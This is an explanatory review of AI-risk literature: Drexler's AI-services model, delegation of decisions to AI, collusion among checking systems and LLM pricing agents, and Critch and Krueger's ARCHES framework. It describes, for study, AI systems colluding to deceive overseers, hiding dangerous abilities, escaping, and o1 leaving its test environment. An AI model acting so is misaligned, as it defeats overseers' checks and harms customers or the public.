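*Book Review*, the Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report, left open whether AI services would remain services. The reviewer expected eventual pressure to build agents if they were more effective than services, and did not understand why Drexler disagreed. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to produce. If developers train systems in simulated worlds, much as evolution trained animals, the systems might naturally develop goals and drives, and the developers might not notice.

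Large language models later acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, without taking any actions, which counts against Gwern's claim that the cleverest systems would have to be agents. But Gwern has pointed out that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents after learning from text alone. A model trained purely to predict can therefore behave as an agent when a user asks it to.

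### Valuable to whom

Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" is most plausible for society as a whole, but an individual owner may find an agent valuable. Someone who wants more money, and doesn't much care how, could order a market analysis, an advertising campaign and a trading program from separate services, but he would have to think of each job and check each result. An agent told to make money would find the jobs itself, including those that only transfer money to him from somebody else. Only the owner would be poorer without this agent, but he decides whether to buy it. Drexler warned of enormous risks if autonomous corporations applied a broad understanding of the world to unconstrained profit maximisation, but he did not see how this danger bears on demand for agents.

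In *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), Peter McCluskey drew on his experience as an investor to consider how tempting it would be to make AI systems more like agents. He invests in many companies and tends to reward them for maximising the discounted value of their future profits, with no end date, and he makes little effort to predict how much they will spend on research. This clearly violates the limits that Drexler wanted on AI services, and McCluskey wasn't sure that investors would behave very differently if companies were a new and risky invention. He concluded that the cost of human monitoring would tempt people to make superhuman systems more like agents. He took the comparison with companies as weak evidence that people would put off the risky parts until after the systems had become superhuman.

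Drexler revisited his position in 2023, after language models arrived. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than a combination of task-focused systems. But he thought language models had made general agents easier to achieve than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would add needless complexity. He now wrote that a single language model with very broad abilities significantly, though not decisively, undercut that argument. His earlier point that rational systems need not pursue grand goals did not reassure him either, because a language model can act out the part of a dangerous agent whether or not doing so is rational.

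If agents are coming anyway, it matters less that services come first. Ngo argued in 2019 that researchers should therefore concentrate on agents even if Drexler was right about the order. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk from agents by 10% removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk from services by 90% removes only 4.5. The comparison would turn out differently if research on services were much easier.

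### What developers had built by 2026

By 2026 the leading developers were selling the same general models both as services and as agents. A customer can ask a model to translate a paragraph, or give it tools and leave it to work for hours. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May 2026. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks.

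A 16-hour job is still bounded, so it can be a service in Drexler's sense, but the model now makes many of the small decisions along the way.

According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, AI labs are making their systems more like agents because it makes business sense and users want it. The page accompanies a book that warns against superhuman AI, so it isn't a neutral source, but few people would dispute the commercial motive. The page also makes the stronger claim that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more "driven", whatever its developers want. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This was resourceful, but o1 was still working on its assigned task, so the episode is weak evidence that it had any other goal.

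Developers have also begun to automate parts of AI research. Drexler's most striking examples in 2023 were language models that generate training data for other language models. He also mentioned training methods that use feedback from an AI system instead of a person. In both cases AI helps to improve AI without any system modifying itself, which fits his model. He added that the strongly self-accelerating research he had discussed in 2019 had not yet occurred.

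His report described agents as products of AI development rather than tools for it. That distinction has weakened, since AI developers now use coding agents in their own work. But an agent that writes code for a new model under human direction still falls short of a machine that rewrites itself.

### Tactical speed and strategic quality

Drexler thought that even if people built agents, they would keep the most important decisions for themselves, and that they could do this without falling behind their competitors.

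He accepted that people would hand over what he called tactical decisions to AI, because a missile-defence system or a high-frequency trader has to respond faster than any person can, and those who insist on human control will lose. Strategic decisions, by contrast, guide actions over a long period, so their quality matters more than their speed. They also have higher stakes, and what would count as success is often less clear.

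Drexler used American nuclear strategy to show that a strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. Officials have planned and revised the American strategy over decades, but it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice.

He also argued that a system able to make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options. The system might leave out any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, and present the rest with their costs, benefits and risks. It would then not have to decide, for example, how much money a given risk to life is worth. A decision-maker in a hurry could scan the list and make a "quick, gut choice". Drexler expected that events requiring a completely new strategy at superhuman speed would be rare, and that senior people would keep their authority unless somebody forced them out.

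He allowed one large exception, which is that more powerful people might remove a decision-maker they no longer trusted. Ngo described how this could happen in a company. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on another system's execution of it, the company no longer has a reason to keep one. It then merges its separate systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

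Shah expected chief executives to last longer. He compared their use of AI to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always follows after checking that they don't lead down a closed road. The check takes little effort because the program has already worked out the route. Ngo answered that a person in this position is more like a board of directors that can stop the AI system, and that the system is the real chief executive. They expected much the same behaviour but disagreed about whether it amounts to human control.

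Gwern's best evidence on this question comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, as programs improved, players increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human errors, including slips of the mouse. People now mostly help to prepare openings before the game. The players were choosing among excellent options, as Drexler recommended, but eventually their choices made the results worse.

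Unlike chess, however, much of strategy has no agreed definition of winning. A person who chooses between economic growth and clean air is partly deciding what to want, and that contribution still has value when a better planner is available. Drexler's claim is therefore stronger for governments than for companies whose owners care only about profit.

The distinction between tactics and strategy also shifts as machines speed up. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time in some process, and machines do the rest *s* times faster than before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

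1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

In Gwern's example of a trading firm, a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's trading speed. A decision that is strategic in Drexler's sense can also become a bottleneck if AI systems speed up the work that follows it. If managers spend one day choosing a plan that takes 89 days to carry out, *h* is only about 1%. If AI systems learn to carry out the plan in one day, the same day of thought takes up half the cycle.

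Managers could respond by approving plans that leave more to the machine, as Drexler suggested for extraordinary circumstances. They would choose the rules in advance, and AI systems would judge whether the conditions had been met. In the nuclear case, that judgement might be the most important one. Gwern saw signs of a similar move towards delegation in military practice. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Drexler had already conceded the tactical use of such weapons, so this counts against him only if delegation spreads to higher-level decisions. Critch, whose view of competitive pressure was the opposite of Drexler's, expected delegation to spread through whole industries.

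### When AI systems check one another

If people come to depend on AI systems for advice they can't check themselves, they will need other AI systems to check it. Drexler wanted his proposers and critics to be useful even if nobody could trust any one of them, which requires that they not collude to deceive their users. He argued that whether they collude depends on circumstances that designers can choose.

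| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Decisions | Repeated, with every action visible | Made once, with most actions hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Many important facts not shared |

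He thought ordinary good design already favours the right-hand column. Users get better answers from several different systems than from one, and better criticism from several different critics, any of which can expose a false answer. Developers can use fixed copies that keep no memory between problems, and give each copy only the information its problem requires.

If each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a false answer, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But if they are copies of one model and respond alike to the same evidence, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. Most of the safety therefore comes from differences between the critics. In 2019 Drexler expected a great variety of specialised systems, which would have supplied these differences automatically. Because a handful of general models are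 behind most products, developers have to create the differences deliberately. In 2023 Drexler thought they could do this through training and prompting, and could also leave out long-term memory and communication between models.

Drexler also considered a worst case, in which superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence from scraps of information and coordinate without communicating. He replied that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were adversarial judges with different knowledge and aims, and that a joint deception would therefore probably fail. His argument is reasonable if the judges have opposed aims. He also assumed that developers can control what information each system receives.

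The best experimental evidence on collusion comes from economics. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The economists measured the result by how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards what a monopolist would earn:

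Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit under a perfect cartel. With two firms, Δ was about 85%. It fell to 64% with three and 56% with four, so collusion did get harder with more firms, as Drexler predicted, but more slowly than one might hope. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

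Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models do it much faster. They put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent was given the price history and its own sales and profits, and could write notes to itself. In the basic market, each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.92.

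The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and never mentioned collusion. In one version of the instructions, they warned against undermining profitability, and in the other they noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs of each version, prices settled above the competitive level, and they were clearly higher with the first version. The agents often expressed concern in their notes about starting a price war, and further tests indicated that this concern helped to keep prices up.

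This experiment met nearly all the conditions in the left-hand column of Drexler's table. It had only two agents, both were copies of the same model, they met repeatedly, and each could see the other's prices. The model had no memory between rounds, but the notes and price history served as its memory. The results fit Drexler's account of when collusion occurs, but they give less support to his confidence that people will prevent it. He imagined one client who sets up all the systems and wants honest answers from them. In a market, each firm sets up its own agent and profits when prices stay high, so only the customers, or a regulator acting for them, have a reason to change the conditions.

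## ARCHES: prepotent AI, and delegation from many people to many systems

In the pricing experiments, each AI agent served its own firm well at customers' expense. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how AI might lead to human extinction. Much of their agenda concerns situations like those experiments, in which many AI systems work for many people. They describe 29 directions for technical research and explain how each might make extinction less likely and how it might backfire.

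Critch and Krueger concentrated on extinction because people can agree fairly easily on what it is and that it would be bad. They did not try to persuade readers that AI will probably cause it. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said he hoped to reach both people who put the chance at 30% and people who put it at 1%. He and Krueger argued that if humanity dies out in the next century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. Natural causes have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance that they will in the next century at 1/(100 + 2), or just under 1%.

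ARCHES calls its goal *existential safety*. Critch had often heard colleagues say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", because they used "AI safety" as a polite way to talk about extinction. He thought AI safety and the prevention of extinction needed separate names. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) makes the same distinction, noting that even if engineers made self-driving cars safe, humanity could still die out from the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

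### Prepotence

The agenda's central term is *prepotence*. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the human habitat, which for now is the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

- The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Changing its course does not count as stopping it.

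Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might make a technology prepotent. An AI system might outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. It might copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for anyone to intervene. Or it might manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. To show that copying could be enough, they point out that a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal if it gets past the animal's immune system.

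Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly every area, including scientific invention, wisdom and social skills. A self-copying machine could be unstoppable without any of these abilities or the broad competence that defines AGI. Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but Critch and Krueger thought his argument relied on AI systems behaving roughly like rational agents, an assumption they wanted to avoid.

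The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, Critch's employer at the time, announced the paper in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). The announcement describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come sooner. This is plausible if prepotence comes from rapid copying, and perhaps if it comes from manipulation. It is less plausible if prepotence comes from scientific ability, because a system that outdid all the world's scientists and engineers would probably have most of what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

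A prepotent technology does not have to be an agent or a single system. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, even if the units don't cooperate or different people built them. Drexler's pool of services could therefore be prepotent as a whole even if each service had a small, bounded job.

Prepotence also depends on the people who might try to stop the technology. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which a war destroys resources that people needed to control or survive an AI technology already in use. The technology becomes deadly although nothing about it has changed. Testing the system's intelligence would not reveal this danger.

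The second condition excludes an important case. A technology is not prepotent if people could stop it by agreeing to, even if they never manage to agree. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that humanity could go extinct this way, able to prevent it right up to the end, but they do not concentrate on such cases. That is a little surprising, since their agenda is so concerned with failures of coordination. They also note that people may find it politically impossible to switch off a system that distributes their food. By the strict definition, that alone does not make the system prepotent.

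Critch and Krueger call a prepotent technology *misaligned* if it would make the world unsurvivable for humans. This is a low standard, since a technology that left everyone alive but miserable would not count as misaligned. They chose it because it is hard to say what alignment with all of humanity would mean.

A technology may cross several thresholds after its release. Once it is transformative, it will change the world greatly, but people may still be able to undo the change. Once it is prepotent, people can at most influence the direction of the change. Once it is also misaligned, they can no longer prevent their extinction. It may cross these thresholds years apart or all at once.

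### Why an unstoppable change would probably be fatal

People can live only in particular conditions. We need oxygen, liquid water, complicated food, air without too many poisons, and suitable temperature, pressure and radiation levels. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A change to the environment that hardly affects machines could therefore kill us, and one that is harmless at first could become fatal if it continued long enough.

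Critch and Krueger call this the *human fragility argument*. Human survival depends on many conditions, and an unstoppable change might violate any of them, even if each particular route to extinction is unlikely. Suppose there are 20 conditions, and the change has a 95% chance of leaving each one intact. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 20 stay intact is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If careful work raises each chance to 99.9%, the total rises to about 98%. These illustrative numbers show why Critch and Krueger thought that prepotent AI would probably be deadly if nobody tried to make it safe, and that coordinated effort could make a large difference.

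Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be uninhabitable. But people would not choose an AI technology at random, and those who built it would also need a habitable environment. Critch and Krueger recognise that the danger depends on which prepotent technologies people would build, but they do not estimate it. Their argument therefore gives more support to the claim that safety would take work than to the claim that people would fail to do that work.

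Research on industrial accidents gives some support to both hopes and fears about keeping prepotent AI safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic failures should be expected in complex systems with tightly coupled parts. Other researchers have studied organisations that run hazardous operations for decades without an accident. But prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely, and Critch and Krueger ask why anyone should take that risk when AI can be highly beneficial without being prepotent.

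### The tree of risks

Critch and Krueger divide the possible catastrophes into types by asking questions about the developers. The first "yes" determines the type.

| Question | Type of risk |
|---|---|
| Was no single team mainly responsible for the technology? | 1a. Uncoordinated development |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was, or would become, prepotent? | 1b. Unrecognised prepotence |
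| Did the team fail to recognise that it was, or would become, misaligned? | 1c. Unrecognised misalignment |
| Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? | 1d. Involuntary deployment |
| Did the team permit it? | 1e. Voluntary deployment |

ARCHES illustrates *uncoordinated development* with an example of two groups. Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages the development of machine-learning software online. The system is not prepotent because it lacks one necessary ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the dangerous technology by itself, and nobody worked on making the combination safe. Some people in both groups may have seen the danger, but each group still had reasons to continue with its own product, much as countries continue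 to emit carbon.

With *unrecognised prepotence*, a team misjudges what its system can do, or doesn't notice that the system has become more powerful since its release. The team's safety work then rests on false assumptions, so the team may also fail to notice that the system is misaligned. The system may behave in ways that hide its abilities. For example, developers who reject every system that shows a dangerous ability may select one that has the ability but doesn't show it. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn to work around the developers' precautions.

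*Unrecognised misalignment* covers teams that know their system is prepotent but wrongly believe it will be good for humanity. The system might deceive them here too, so agentic deception can lead to catastrophe through either branch, though neither requires it.

An *involuntary deployment* might begin with an accident, a theft by hackers or soldiers, or a running system that acquires the goal of escaping and succeeds. It might also follow an authorised release, if users or other systems interact with the technology in ways that make it deadly. A *voluntary deployment* requires developers who do not care about human survival, who hope to use the technology as a threat, or who have accepted a confused argument for deploying it, possibly one made by an AI system.

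The tree is more useful for assigning responsibility than for comparing causes. Its first question is whether a single team was responsible, so a deceptive AI system that several companies built without coordinating would count as uncoordinated development. A large total under 1a would therefore not show that interactions between systems are more dangerous than hidden goals.

ARCHES also describes four social conditions that make these catastrophes more likely: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and impaired discussion of existential safety. Critch and Krueger do not claim this second list is complete.

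ARCHES describes a *development race* in which two teams hope to gain wealth or power by deploying the better AI system. Both know that their systems might be dangerous, but each moves resources from safety to performance to avoid losing. The race leaves them less time to check their systems' capabilities, alignment and security, and less reason to coordinate with each other. A military team may deliberately deploy a dangerous system in a desperate attempt to win. A race can thus contribute to every type of catastrophe in the table.

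*Economic displacement* becomes an existential risk if automated companies can sustain an economy without people, a possibility that Critch later developed into his production web. *Enfeeblement* means that people become physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them. A weakened society might then mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from a more capable one. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking traits such as attention span, literacy and numeracy to detect any decline.

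*Impaired discussion* might result from false alarms, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction, each of which would make it harder for researchers to talk honestly about extinction. Critch and Krueger offered no technical research direction for this problem, though they thought social scientists might help.

### One city's traffic under four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger organise their research directions around *delegation*, in which people give AI systems responsibility for a task. They prefer delegation to alignment as an organising idea because it extends more easily to groups. Alignment has a fairly clear meaning for one system and one person, but with several systems it might mean that each one serves its own user, or that all of them together serve everybody.

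Successful delegation requires three human abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is telling it what to do. *Control* is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs to know what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his building access.

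The agenda labels each case by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems. A well-organised institution can count as one stakeholder. Systems count as separate if information can move quickly within each one but only slowly between them. A city's traffic can illustrate all four cases.

In *single/single* delegation, the city's traffic department uses one AI system to set all the lights. The engineers need to understand the system well enough to predict what it will do in a snowstorm. They also need to give it suitable instructions, since a system that minimises average waiting time may keep a few drivers on a quiet side street waiting far too long. If something goes wrong, they need to be able to put the lights back on fixed timers. But Critch and Krueger warn that many people might suffer or die if an AI system managing a city's electricity deferred to one person's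 decision to shut it down.

In *single/multi* delegation, the department gives each district its own AI system. One system can shorten the queues in its district by sending cars into the next, so the engineers have to understand what the systems do together. They also have to divide the work and specify how much weight each system should give to the rest of the city. Control becomes harder because a shutdown procedure that is safe for one system may not be safe for all of them at once, just as a hospital can give one doctor the day off but not every doctor.

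Critch and Krueger suggest a mathematical model for this case, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, *n* systems choose actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and all of them receive the same reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

Here *s* is the state of the whole city, which the reward depends on. Each district system sees only part of it, so the systems can get in one another's way even though they share a goal.

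In *multi/single* delegation, the city, the bus company, the ambulance service and the residents share one AI system. They all need to understand it, and if they come to distrust it, they may need to discuss it where it cannot observe them. They have to agree on how much one ambulance's delay matters compared with a thousand commuters' delays, and there is a large body of theory on combining preferences like these. They also have to decide who can shut the system down. A single party can disrupt the whole city if any of them can shut it down, or keep a dangerous system running if all of them must agree.

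In an example of *multi/multi* delegation, neighbouring cities, taxi firms, delivery companies and navigation app makers each have their own AI systems. An app sends drivers down a residential street to avoid a queue. The city's system responds by lengthening the red lights there, and the app then sends drivers down another street. Every owner may understand, instruct and control its own system perfectly without anyone understanding or controlling the resulting traffic.

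Traffic is one of the easier cases, because a government can make rules for every car on its roads. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave the example of a "peace treaty" between the cars of Uber and Waymo, two companies then developing self-driving vehicles. He thought countries would find it much harder to make rules for one another's AI systems, because no regulator has authority over them all.

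### The multiplicity thesis

Someone might hope to solve the single/single case and deal with the others much later. Critch and Krueger argued that there might not be much time in between. According to their *multiplicity thesis*, soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for others to share control of it or to reproduce what it can do. They give four reasons:

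- Outsiders will want to own or help control a system that can affect them so much.
- Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they had not expected to succeed and so never settled the question.
- Its creators can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups will see what it can do and want to build their own, out of curiosity as well as for profit.

The first two reasons lead to more stakeholders and the other two to more systems. All four concern incentives, so they make a multipolar world likely but not certain. If the first system improved quickly enough, its owners might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could copy it. They might then have more to gain by keeping the system than by selling it.

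If the thesis is right, progress on single/single delegation can do harm. Suppose researchers learn how to make an AI system do what its owner wants, and companies sell such systems to many customers. The systems immediately begin to affect one another, though developers designed and tested each for a single owner. Single/single research helps later research on the harder cases, but companies that deploy its results too early create a problem that nobody has yet learned to solve. People usually learn from such mistakes, but human extinction would make that impossible.

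Critch and Krueger considered whether ordinary politics would be enough. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, and engineers developed the internet's basic protocols together without a formal hierarchy. As evidence against this possibility, ARCHES cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in the American stock market, and the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged behind their weapons.

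Critch and Krueger also asked readers to imagine that in ten years half of all people will be able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance greatly. But if the fastest-growing industries polluted, people might ruin the environment before their institutions could respond. People might also use their new abilities to fight for power.

ARCHES does not predict which outcome is more likely, but it recommends preparing for multi/multi delegation before the world needs it. This is sensible if the effort of preparing is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe. But that reasoning does not show that researchers should work on multi/multi delegation before problems that might cause a catastrophe sooner.

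### Harm that is nobody's job to prevent

Speaking for himself, Critch went further, telling the Future of Life Institute interviewer that existential risk was "most likely to obtain through externalities" between interacting AI systems. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Critch's example was Alice, who pollutes the air to get to work on time. If the trip is worth $10 to her and does $100 of harm, spread evenly over a million people, her own share of the harm is a hundredth of a cent, so she drives. If everyone reasons this way, everyone can end up worse off, even though nobody wanted polluted air.

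Critch expected AI companies to work hard on any danger the public would clearly blame them for. He also expected them to solve much of single/single alignment, because customers pay for systems that do what they want. He even counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films people would like, as an alignment problem. He thought the failures would come from problems that no single company, industry or country was responsible for.

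Critch compared this to an unexpected medical bill. The doctor's office did not get the insurer's approval, the doctor did not notice, and the patient did not know to check. None of them wanted the patient to go without care, and each could reasonably blame the others. He thought humanity would die from a failure of this kind on a much larger scale. Machines could keep an economy running while it gradually destroyed conditions that people need but machines do not.

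The medical bill is a good example of how responsibility can disappear, but a failure that killed everyone would be much more visible, and people would presumably try to stop it long before the end. Critch's conclusion therefore depends on people noticing too late, being unable to agree, or no longer having the power to act.

Unlike Critch, his co-author Krueger expected that commercial incentives would fail to produce a good enough solution to single/single delegation in time. If so, this simplest case could itself cause a catastrophe before the more complicated ones became important.

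### Critch's ranking of research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, Critch gave ten existing fields scores out of ten, which he called "entirely subjective". The table lists the fields he considered most helpful first. "Zero" in the second column means that the research need not involve a human stakeholder.

| Research area | Simplest case | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
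|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
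| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The low scores for preference learning and out-of-distribution robustness were controversial, since both fields are central to alignment. Preference learning teaches AI systems what people want, and out-of-distribution robustness keeps systems working in conditions not covered in training. Critch thought companies would fund both anyway, and that further progress would mainly bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored poorly because it could help companies deploy fleets of machines that cooperate with one another and exclude people.

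The highest scores went to fields that might help society govern AI. Interpretability makes the reasoning of AI systems understandable, accountability research makes it easier to hold people responsible for what their systems do, and computational social choice studies how algorithms can combine many people's views into one decision. Critch argued that companies can more easily dismiss a public demand as unreasonable if meeting it would take ten more years of research rather than one. Early research on these techniques can therefore make later regulation possible.

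He also calculated how safe individual systems would have to be in a world that used them widely. Suppose people carry out some AI operation a million times, each time with the same independent probability *p* of avoiding disaster. To be just 55% confident that all million operations are safe, they need

*p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 99.99994%

A thousand successful trials would be far too few to establish such a figure, especially if conditions kept changing. Critch's calculation is a reason to study how AI affects society as a whole, but it also seems to be a reason to value robustness research more than he did. He rated that research 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, even though he thought it was educational for this same reason.

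Part of the explanation is that Critch assumed companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research changes the release date more than the quality. In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If reliability becomes easier to achieve, they may release systems that are slower but more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real deployments that he could treat it as almost the only factor. The disagreement is partly empirical, and neither offered data on past releases.

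Rohin Shah, who had earlier questioned Drexler's model, objected that the ranking undervalued research that Critch's own plan would need. He wrote that most public demands on AI companies will be for systems with a property that is easy to name but hard to define, such as fairness. Developers first have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, then find a training signal that rewards it, and finally use robustness research to make the behaviour last in new situations. Much of preference learning provides something close to that training signal. Shah expected this approach to work within a decade for some demands, such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

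This is a strong objection, because a law requiring fair AI achieves little if nobody can train a fair system. But it does not fully address Critch's worry about speed, since the same training methods would also help companies release other products sooner.

Shah also disagreed with Critch about the size of the risk. He had estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing about them, and he was inclined to give the dangers of many interacting systems a similar probability. Critch thought those dangers were far more likely to cause extinction. Shah reasoned that governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent such disasters, especially any that could kill everyone. He thought intent alignment was easier to make progress on, but that far fewer people in his community were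 working on the other dangers. He ended up unsure which a technically skilled researcher should work on.

In comments on the post, Daniel Filan raised a practical version of the philosopher's question about who decides what is fair. He warned that public demands for accountability can be unjust or useless, such as when established companies influence regulations to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but he valued early laws such as Europe's data-protection regulation for getting governments involved at all.

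In replies from 2021, Critch said that giving everyone a more powerful and better-aligned AI system would not automatically make society healthier, and might be like turning up the volume on everyone in a room. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent and recognisably beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he thought, people would fight over what the systems were doing and whom they served.

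## Several principals, several systems: aggregation and bargaining

Critch's worry that people would fight over whom AI systems serve applies to both multi/single and multi/multi delegation. In multi/single delegation, several people share one system, so somebody has to decide how much each person's wishes count. In multi/multi delegation, where each person has a separate system, they can all end up worse off than necessary even if every system does what its owner wants.

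Social choice theory covers the first situation, and bargaining theory, which studies how parties with different interests reach agreements or fail to, covers the second. Critch and Russell (2017) point out in *Servant of Many Masters* that researchers pioneered both during the Cold War, when it was urgent to understand how rival institutions might cooperate.

### Sharing one system

A system's principals are the people or groups it serves. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The robot follows a policy, a rule that determines what it does in every situation it might meet.

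Alice and Bob would presumably want a Pareto-optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for either of them without making it worse for the other. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi describes such policies. If the principals agree about how likely each outcome is under each policy, then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities:

*w*₁ E[*U*₁] + *w*₂ E[*U*₂]

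The weights, which are at least 0 and add up to 1, exist for a geometric reason. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. The robot can toss a coin to choose between two policies, so it can also reach every point on the line between them, and the set of reachable points has no dents. Each point on the outer edge is therefore the furthest one in some direction, and that direction gives the weights.

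If Alice's weight is *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore splits the cake when *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives all of it to one person.

The theorem doesn't determine which weight Alice and Bob should choose. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, but as Critch (2017) remarked in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. Each nation would compare the deal with its best alternative, such as building its own system, and those alternatives are not part of the theorem.

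### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also depends on shared beliefs, as Critch showed with an example. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values the whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Going by their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this to a certain half.

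No robot with fixed weights can offer them this. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the cake if *r* is below 1/3, gives it to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, and splits it if *r* is between those values. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but one of the owners still can expect no more than 20.

The better policy amounts to a bet on the colour. Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy settles bets in this way. The system has to judge how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and it has to change the weights as it makes observations:

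new *w*ⱼ ∝ *w*ⱼ × Pⱼ(observations | actions)

Here Pⱼ is the probability that principal *j* would have given in advance to what the system observed, given the actions it took.

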